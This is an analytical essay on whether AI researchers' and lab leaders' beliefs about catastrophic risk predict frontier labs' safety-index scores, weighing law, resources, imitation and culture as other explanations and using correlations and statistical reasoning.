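Sorting nine labs into three groups at random would, on average, account for (3 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1), or 25%, of the variation. The 30% is barely higher. The 53% is well above it, but of the 504 ways to divide these labs into groups of five, three and one, 37 (7%) account for at least as much. Mistral also inflates the figure. It is the only lab in its group, so the calculation attributes its entire low score to its country, whatever the real reason for it.

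The remaining 47% lies within countries, almost all of it among the five American labs, so national belief can't explain it.

The regional medians explain less of the variation than country does because they take only two values, one for the Chinese labs and one for the rest. This split accounts for 22% of the variation, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

Beliefs could help predict a lab's score whichever direction the relationship runs. Predicting each lab's score from the average of the other eight gives a typical error (root mean square) of 0.90 points. Averaging only the other labs with the same regional median reduces the error slightly, to 0.85. But belief adds nothing to this prediction beyond whether the lab is Chinese, because grouping the labs that way gives the same error.

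### Leaders and their labs

A lab's leader is more directly involved in its decisions than researchers across its country are. A simple way to compare leaders is to score them 2 if they have publicly treated catastrophe as a serious danger, 1 if they have said little about it, and 0 if they have mostly dismissed it or played it down.

| Lab | Leader's stated concern | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 2.66 |
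| OpenAI | 2 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0.33 |

The correlation is 0.51, in the direction expected if beliefs predict practice. The index gives some credit for worried statements, which could produce such a correlation by itself. But the correlation is still 0.49 when the scores are recalculated without existential safety and information sharing, the two of the six domains in which leaders' views matter most.

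With only nine labs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about −0.23 to 0.88, so the true relationship could be very strong, absent or slightly negative.

xAI is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that a leader's worry makes a lab careful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports that Elon Musk was raising billions of dollars for xAI when he gave his 10–20% estimate. His concern has had some practical effect, since he publicly supported a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found xAI itself largely silent on policy, and saw a gap between what Musk says and what his company does. Without xAI, the correlation rises to 0.64.

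Mistral counts just as much against the view that leaders' beliefs don't matter. Arthur Mensch has called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence a "pseudo-religious endeavor" and the discussion of existential risk "ill defined", and his lab has the lowest score. A small company might score badly whatever its chief executive believed, but a low score is also what one would expect from a lab whose chief executive thinks the danger is imaginary. Without Mistral, the correlation falls to 0.37. Without both companies, it is 0.52, almost the same as the original figure.

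Z.ai and Meta are less extreme exceptions, since Z.ai has the more worried leader but the lower score.

The correlation depends as much on the coding as on the choice of labs. In the interview where he gave his estimate, Musk also said that AI was "most likely going to be great", and Fortune (2026) describes him as consistently utopian about its future. Giving him a 1 for mixed messages raises the correlation to 0.64. Sam Altman's statements have also varied, and giving him a 1 instead lowers it to 0.35. Both changes are reasonable, so a researcher could get quite close to a preferred answer by choosing how to code the statements.

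Comparing a lab with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because the company's nationality and much else stay the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. American researchers' opinions can't explain why two American companies moved in opposite directions. Musk's opinions can't easily explain xAI's fall either, since he was still warning of catastrophe in 2026.

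Meta's rise fits the belief explanation better. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about existential risk, left in November 2025. Alexandr Wang, who now leads its superintelligence work, had argued before joining that such systems could help "rogue actors" make biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta put more emphasis on catastrophic risks after this change of leadership. But legal deadlines were approaching at the same time, and Mark Zuckerberg remained in charge of the company, so this case doesn't show whether the change in leaders' beliefs or the deadlines mattered.

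### Seven years of the same median

Researchers' median estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, but lab safety practice changed. None of the nine companies in the index had a safety framework at the time of the 2016 or 2022 survey. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, a month before the latest survey with published results, and five of the nine had one by mid-2026.

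The typical researcher's estimate did not change, so it can't explain why the first frameworks appeared when they did. Another measure of the same belief fits the prediction even less well. The share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, just as the first frameworks were appearing.

This comparison leaves several ways for belief to have mattered:

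- Researchers may want more safety work without thinking that catastrophe is more likely. The share who said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. That attitude is closer to what labs do than an estimate of extinction is, and it rose before the frameworks appeared.
- The danger may have seemed closer. In 2022 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and a year later by 2047. A 5% risk that might arrive during one's own career is a better reason to act now than the same risk a generation later.
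- A steady belief may start to affect decisions only when something else changes. A lab head who has always put the risk at 5% has little reason to test a weak model for help with biological weapons, but good reason to test a strong one.
- The median researcher may have stayed put while the people who run labs became more worried.
- Opinions may have changed since the 2023 survey, and most of the frameworks are more recent than that.

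Most importantly, this compares years rather than countries. It would bear directly on national differences only if researchers in one country had become more worried while those in another had not, and labs in the first country had then changed their safety practice more. The regional median estimates of extinction risk cover only one year, so nobody can compare changes in worry between countries yet.

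### What averages hide

A correlation between countries can differ completely from the correlation between the people or organisations in them. The classic demonstration is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), in which the sociologist Robinson used the 1930 United States census to study the connection between being born abroad and being illiterate.

Among individuals aged ten and over, Robinson found a correlation of 0.118 between being foreign-born and being illiterate. About 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the country. But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.526. States with more immigrants generally had less illiteracy, probably because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was better educated. Someone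 who saw only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans.

The correlation became even stronger, −0.619, when Robinson grouped the states into nine large regions. Larger groups average away more of the differences between people, so the correlation between group averages can look very strong. The comparison here has only three groups, and they are countries, which are larger still.

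The AI figures are just as sensitive to grouping. The correlation between the regional medians and the three countries' mean scores is −0.24 if DeepMind counts as American and −0.83 if it counts as European.

Robinson also worked out how the two kinds of correlation are related. In terms of belief and practice, his formula can be rearranged as

*r* = √(*b* × *s*) × *r*(between) + √((1 − *b*) × (1 − *s*)) × *r*(within),

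where *r* is the correlation across all labs, *b* is the share of the variation in leaders' beliefs that lies between countries, *s* is the same share for safety scores, and the other two terms are the correlations between countries and within them.

Under the formula, a small national difference in belief can add little to the overall correlation. Suppose that lab leaders differ between countries about as much as researchers do. The smallest gap compatible with the medians is 50% of Asian-educated researchers and 44% of the others putting the extinction risk at 10% or more. In that case *b* is only about 0.3% and, with *s* at 53%, even a perfect correlation between countries would add just 0.04 to the overall correlation. If the gap is as wide as 60% against 38%, *b* is about 5% and countries could add at most 0.16. Any connection between belief and safety practice must therefore come mostly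 from differences within countries, which are lost when surveys report national averages.

### Too few labs

With nine labs, a correlation has to be at least 0.67, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. None of the correlations between belief and the scores of all nine labs is that large. If the true correlation were 0.3, which is moderate by social science standards, a study of nine labs would have only about a 12% chance of detecting it.

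The number of labs needed for an 80% chance follows from a standard approximation:

*n* = (2.80 ÷ *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)).

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 labs, and detecting one of 0.3 requires about 85. A correlation of 0.19, the earlier rough estimate of how closely national opinion might track a lab's conduct, would require about 215. The world has far fewer than 85 frontier labs.

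Adding more American and Chinese labs would help test whether leaders' beliefs matter, but would do little to test whether national beliefs do. All the labs in a country share the same national median belief, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of countries. With three countries, the correlation would have to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant.

### Noisy measures

Random errors in measuring beliefs or practice make a real correlation between them look weaker than it is. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(reliability of the belief measure × reliability of the practice measure), where a reliability of 1 means no error. With invented but plausible values, reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.3.

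Beliefs about catastrophe are especially hard to measure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people who give a figure for "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, mean different things by it. Some mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Comparing two lab heads' figures may therefore not show whether they agree about the future.

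Random error can't reconcile the correlation of −0.47 with the prediction that Chinese labs should do better, because it pulls correlations towards zero and doesn't turn a positive one negative. Systematic error could, if Chinese labs do much more than they publish. Their true scores might then be close to the American ones or even higher. Tests of the models themselves give some reason to think the gap is smaller than it looks, but none to think the Chinese labs are ahead.

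### Whether practice changes belief

Even a clear correlation between leaders' worries and their labs' scores would not show which came first. Alarming test results can make a lab's staff more worried, but people who earn their living building AI may come to think it is safer than they otherwise would.

Survey respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%, which is weak evidence that working for a company doesn't change people's views much. But Grace and colleagues found that industry's share of respondents was only 61% of its share of non-respondents, so the people in industry who took part may be unusual. "Industry" also includes many companies that train no frontier models, and two opposite effects could cancel out in the median. It would be more informative to ask the same researchers for their estimates before they join a lab and again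 two years later.

### The wrong people

A good objection to this evidence is that the surveys measured the wrong people's beliefs. Researchers who don't run labs don't decide what DeepSeek or Alibaba does, so it makes sense that their opinions fail to predict it. On this view, the right test uses the beliefs of the people who decide. The closest available test compares leaders' beliefs with their labs' practice and gives a correlation of about 0.5 in the expected direction.

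The reply is right about the survey, and it makes the failure of the national comparison much less damaging to the idea that belief matters. But accepting it means giving up the original claim. If researchers' opinions are weak evidence of what the people in charge believe, a national survey of researchers predicts lab safety poorly, however strongly the people in charge act on their beliefs.

The reply can also become impossible to refute. Someone who thinks beliefs predict practice might say that Musk isn't really worried, or he would run xAI differently. That may be true. But if we infer a leader's beliefs from the lab's conduct, belief will match practice in every case, so the match is not evidence that one predicts the other.

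To avoid this, researchers would have to decide in advance whose beliefs count and measure those beliefs separately from the lab's conduct. They could anonymously survey the executives, board members and safety leads of every frontier lab, then compare the answers with what the labs did over the following year. If labs whose leaders and safety staff were more worried took no more care than the others, anyone who thinks beliefs predict practice would need a different reply.

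## Other explanations: law, money, imitation and culture

Labs may take more or less care for reasons unrelated to anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk. The law may require precautions, labs may lack money or chips, they may copy one another, or their society may fear other dangers more. Each explanation implies something about particular labs, so it can be checked against their records.

### What the law requires

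A company usually has to satisfy the government before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with regulators. A national standard explains how to do the assessment. It is formally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute points out that regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. The 2024 version required a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of test questions. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

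Since September 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated content. Companies that break its binding rules risk fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend their services.

China's government added two more sets of rules in April 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). One bans virtual partners for minors. The other requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed, with an extra round of expert review for some high-risk projects. These reviews could matter more for catastrophic risk than the content tests do, because they happen before the work starts rather than before launch. But much depends on standards that Chinese institutes have yet to write, including those for assessing risk.

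None of China's binding national rules explicitly addresses frontier risks. The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a dangerous model used only inside a lab. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed a general AI law, but articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were not yet right for one.

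The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply and lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission could not fine these providers until August 2026.

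In the United States, the main laws on frontier AI come from the states. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that both SB 53 and the European code mention loss of control. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. The federal government has mostly intervened case by case, as when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

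### What the law explains

If labs do little more than the law requires, Chinese labs should do well where regulators test them and badly elsewhere. This matches the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both received a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. But DeepSeek is subject to the same rules and got only a D- for current harms. The five American-owned labs all fall under California's law, yet their overall scores range from 0.65 to 2.66. The law may set a minimum, but it doesn't explain why some labs do much more than others.

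The five American-owned labs in the index were not obeying a law when they published their first safety frameworks, though they may have anticipated one. All five published before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic did so more than two years before. The law may look like a better explanation here because none of the other four labs had published a framework by June 2026. If five of the nine had published at random, the chance of getting exactly those five would be 1 in 126.

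The law had a clearer effect on later documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the four dangers named in the European code. In it, OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Those are essentially California's figures. In its own Preparedness Framework, the company set the threshold at thousands of deaths.

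Mistral came last in the index although its home region has the strictest law, but this is weaker evidence against the legal explanation than it seems. American labs that sell in Europe have the same duties, so European law gives no reason to expect Mistral to do better than they do. The index's evidence also ended two months before the Commission could fine anyone. Mistral may also have a framework that it hasn't published. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, provides for publishing summaries of the framework and of model reports only "as necessary".

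If the legal explanation is right, Mistral should improve once fines are possible. If the next few editions of the index show little improvement, the law will look much less important.

### Chips, money and distance from the frontier

Safety work takes money and computing power, and Chinese labs are short of computing power. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks in late 2022. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Chinese developers had to catch up with less hardware. The restrictions have since eased for some companies. An article from Fudan University cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that Washington had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by about ten Chinese companies. The article names Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among them, but not Z.ai or DeepSeek.

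A lab behind the frontier may also have less reason to test for extreme dangers. If criminals can already use a stronger model, a weaker one gives them little extra help. METR used this reasoning in its template, which exempts a model from the rules on protecting unreleased weights if a better open-weight model is on the market, since a thief could download that one for free.

Both arguments imply that poorer and less advanced labs will do less. Mistral, a small company behind the frontier, fits this pattern. So does DeepSeek, which had no model among the ten best when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for the index. But xAI had plenty of money and chips and still scored below Z.ai, and Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, got an F for existential safety. Anthropic, by contrast, published its first framework as a two-year-old start-up. Money makes safety work easier,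 but it evidently doesn't ensure that a lab does any.

The argument from distance also depends on which models a lab is compared with. Because people can run an open-weight model without guardrails, a lab that releases one can trail the best closed models and still give attackers something new. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, according to Z.ai's own figures, reproduced in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). The model added nothing compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher, but its predecessor GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, had scored only 24.4.

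### The Chinese debate on open weights

Chinese labs have strong commercial reasons to publish their weights. Scientific American reported that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 three days after unveiling it because it had run short of computing capacity. With the weights, other companies could run the model on their own machines. Open releases also bring publicity to little-known labs, but labs can lose money on them. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* describes a split within Moonshot between researchers who favoured openness and a marketing team that wanted the higher revenue of a closed model.

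The government also has reasons to support open models. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open models help China's domestic chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

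Chinese officials may be changing their minds about open releases. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Reuters revealed nine days before Xi's speech that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options that included barring public releases. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts expected tighter regulation as Chinese models caught up. But a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thought it unclear whether such restrictions came from worry about AI's behaviour or from a wish to keep valuable technology at home. If the motive is to keep technology at home, a ban on open releases would reduce the danger of misuse abroad even though fear of catastrophe didn't prompt it.

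A lab's dependence on open weights should also affect which precautions it takes. A closed lab can limit a dangerous ability to approved customers and keep selling the rest of the model. A lab that relies on open releases would lose its main way of reaching users if it withheld the weights permanently, so it should prefer to delay their release or weaken the model first.

### What Chinese labs did as they caught up

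Z.ai and Moonshot did almost exactly that in 2026. On 14 August, Z.ai announced it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights on 28 August. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

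Z.ai wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, so only the speed can have been a surprise. Two weeks gave defenders some time to fix flaws, but Z.ai admitted it could not control the model once the weights were public.

In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Internetua's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters, explains that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and training environments. The model's score on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the model was still better at hacking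 than the previous version.

The company made the argument from distance when it said it did not want to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. By that standard, a lab needs to withhold a model's weights only if the model would be better at hacking than anything else available.

The timing supports the view that position matters, since Chinese labs began to restrict their models once the models were dangerous enough for restrictions to be useful. Law could instead explain Moonshot's decision. A week before its announcement, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws automatically. Law explains Z.ai's decision less well, because Z.ai acted two months before that proposal, although it had already attended the Commerce Ministry's meeting.

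Catching up has so far led Chinese labs to take precautions mainly against hacking, a danger they can easily measure in tests and one that worries their government. It has not led them to make similar sacrifices to guard against loss of control.

### Why safety frameworks look alike

Organisations in the same field tend to become similar even when this doesn't make them work better. In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons. Governments and powerful partners impose the same demands on everyone. Managers who are unsure what to do copy organisations that seem successful. And professionals who trained together or move between employers take the same ideas with them.

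Imitation, staff movement and law have probably all helped to spread safety frameworks. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and a lab tried it out that September. By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such policies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Staff moving between OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors spread the idea further, and laws then made such policies compulsory for some developers.

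The frameworks also have similar contents. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, all of which are also on OpenAI's list. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026) describes a shared "documentary grammar", in which a company responds to a worry about a model's abilities with thresholds, tests, safeguards and internal review before disclosing part of the result.

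If labs copy one another, their safety frameworks should share weaknesses, and they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded these frameworks in 2025 and found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. Some of these gaps may exist because the problems are hard, rather than because labs copied each other. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for vague limits on risk, since American nuclear regulators use a target of no more than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

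Imitation can also explain why later frameworks might be worse. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied how civil service reform spread among American cities between 1880 and 1935. Early adopters tended to have practical reasons for the reform, while later cities adopted it largely because respectable cities were expected to. If labs behave similarly, the first to publish frameworks should have the best ones.

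The earlier a lab published its first safety framework, the higher its grade for safety frameworks in the 2026 index. Anthropic published in September 2023 (B-), OpenAI in December 2023 (C+), Google DeepMind in May 2024 (C), Meta in February 2025 (C-), and xAI later that month, in draft (D). The chance of five labs falling into that order at random is 1 in 120. But early publishers have had more time to improve their documents. The pattern would also be expected if beliefs affected practice, because founders who feared a catastrophe may have started sooner and worked harder.

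Imitation is a weaker explanation for why some labs lack frameworks. METR published an earlier version of its template in English, French and Chinese and put it in the public domain, so Mistral and Z.ai could have adapted a text in their own languages. Perhaps labs copy only those they see as peers. The 17 Chinese companies that signed the same pledge in December 2024 may have been following one another and their regulators rather than labs in San Francisco. In that case, imitation could produce national differences in safety practice even if researchers everywhere held the same beliefs.

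### Policies that don't guide the work

An organisation can copy a policy without following it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, not because they help with the work. When such a policy gets in the way, managers keep it on paper and let staff carry on as before. To protect this arrangement, they avoid close inspection and define their goals vaguely, or they count activities instead of results. A hospital, for example, might report how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured.

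Much of what the index's reviewers found fits this description. Labs rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so violations are hard to detect. xAI has thresholds but no procedure connecting them to decisions about releases. The Future of Life Institute also reports a gap between whistleblowing policies and the treatment of staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

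Later research suggests that the gap should be widest where the chief executive has a lot of power over the board. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in 2001 that American companies often announced share buybacks and then did not carry them out, especially under such chief executives. Musk and Zuckerberg both have unusually firm control of their companies. The reviewers found no defined decision-making authority in xAI's framework, and they criticised Meta's for giving the board no power over releases. Two companies are too few to confirm the pattern, but it explains xAI better than Musk's stated beliefs do.

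Decoupling is not complete, however. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days, and Anthropic restricted Mythos. Conversely, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 without a published framework that required it to. Grading labs only on their policies would therefore overrate xAI and underrate Z.ai.

### Culture and the choice of dangers

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that no society can worry about every danger, so people focus on those that threaten their way of life. Members of hierarchies, such as large bureaucracies, fear disorder and disobedience. People whose way of life depends on the market fear limits on enterprise. Small, egalitarian groups that distrust big institutions fear vast and irreversible harm from technology, and blame government and business for it.

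The theory fits some of the evidence well. Chinese regulators put political content first in their tests, as one would expect of a hierarchy. Zuckerberg's complaint that centralised regulation is more dangerous than AI is close to the view described in the book's chapter on markets. Anthropic's founders, who left a larger company over its governance and warn of catastrophe, resemble the egalitarian groups, though they now run a very large company themselves.

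Examples that fit the theory are easy to find, but this is also a weakness, because almost any lab can be assigned to a type once its behaviour is known. Researchers who measured people's cultural outlooks separately found a modest link with perceived risk. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg concluded in 2000 that the theory had explained no more than 5–10% of the variation in how risky people think things are.

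Douglas and Wildavsky also wrote about ways of organising social life, and every country contains several of them. A simpler claim, that some nations are more cautious than others, is easier to check. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on "uncertainty avoidance", or how uncomfortable people are with ambiguous situations. France scored 86, the United States 46 and China 30. If this determined how careful labs were, the French lab would rank first and the Chinese labs last. Mistral, the French lab, came last, behind all three Chinese labs. This is a crude test, because Hofstede warned against equating uncertainty avoidance with avoiding risk, but it doesn't support the claim.

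National culture cannot explain why Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI, or why Z.ai scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek. A country's culture, like its median belief, is the same for all its labs, so either can explain at most 53% of the variation in scores. Company culture could explain more, but that would be a difference between companies rather than countries.

### The certainty trough

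How close people are to a technology may matter more than their nationality. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the development of missile guidance systems and found that the engineers who produced the accuracy data knew its flaws and had doubts. Those one step away, such as managers who relied on the data and were committed to the programme, were much more confident. Outsiders who opposed the programme were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the confident people in the middle form a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

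O'Donovan and colleagues used this idea in their survey of AI researchers and concluded that those closest to the technology were more uncertain. Their evidence shows that opinions vary widely among researchers, which doesn't mean that individual researchers are uncertain. They also found that researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to think the public worries too much about AI. Company researchers may be in the trough, loyal to the technology without having built the models they rely on, or they may know more. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

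For labs, the theory suggests that people who test frontier models themselves should be less sure the models are safe than people who hear about the tests second-hand. MiniMax and Z.ai both became more careful after their own models surprised them, while Mensch, whose company trails the frontier, is confident that the extreme dangers are exaggerated. But doubt about safety doesn't always lead to restraint. In the same survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

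### The hard cases

xAI, Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek are the most useful labs for comparing the explanations, because each is an awkward case for at least one of them. The last row uses the beliefs of each lab's leader, because national medians do worse.

| Explanation | xAI | Mistral | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | May explain why it keeps a framework, but not why the framework is weak | Fails so far, though fines became possible only in August 2026 | Explains its better grade for current harms, but not the delay of GLM-5.3 | Doesn't explain why it scored below Z.ai under the same rules |
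| Money and position | Fails: it had ample money and chips | Fits: it is small and behind the frontier | Fits: it took more care as its models caught up | Fits: outside tests and a written policy followed a stronger model |
| Imitation and decoupling | Fits: it has a framework that doesn't bind its decisions | Partly fits: it signs what others sign, but has not copied their frameworks | Partly fits: it signed pledges without writing a framework, but delayed a model anyway | Possible: its policy came after Chinese rivals had restricted their models |
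| National culture | Can't explain the gap with Anthropic | Fails if France is more cautious than the United States | Fits the emphasis on content, but not the delay | Can't explain the gap with Z.ai |
| Leader's belief | Fails: a worried leader and a low score | Fits: a dismissive leader and the lowest score | Fits the delay, but not the low score | Untested: its leader has said nothing on the subject |
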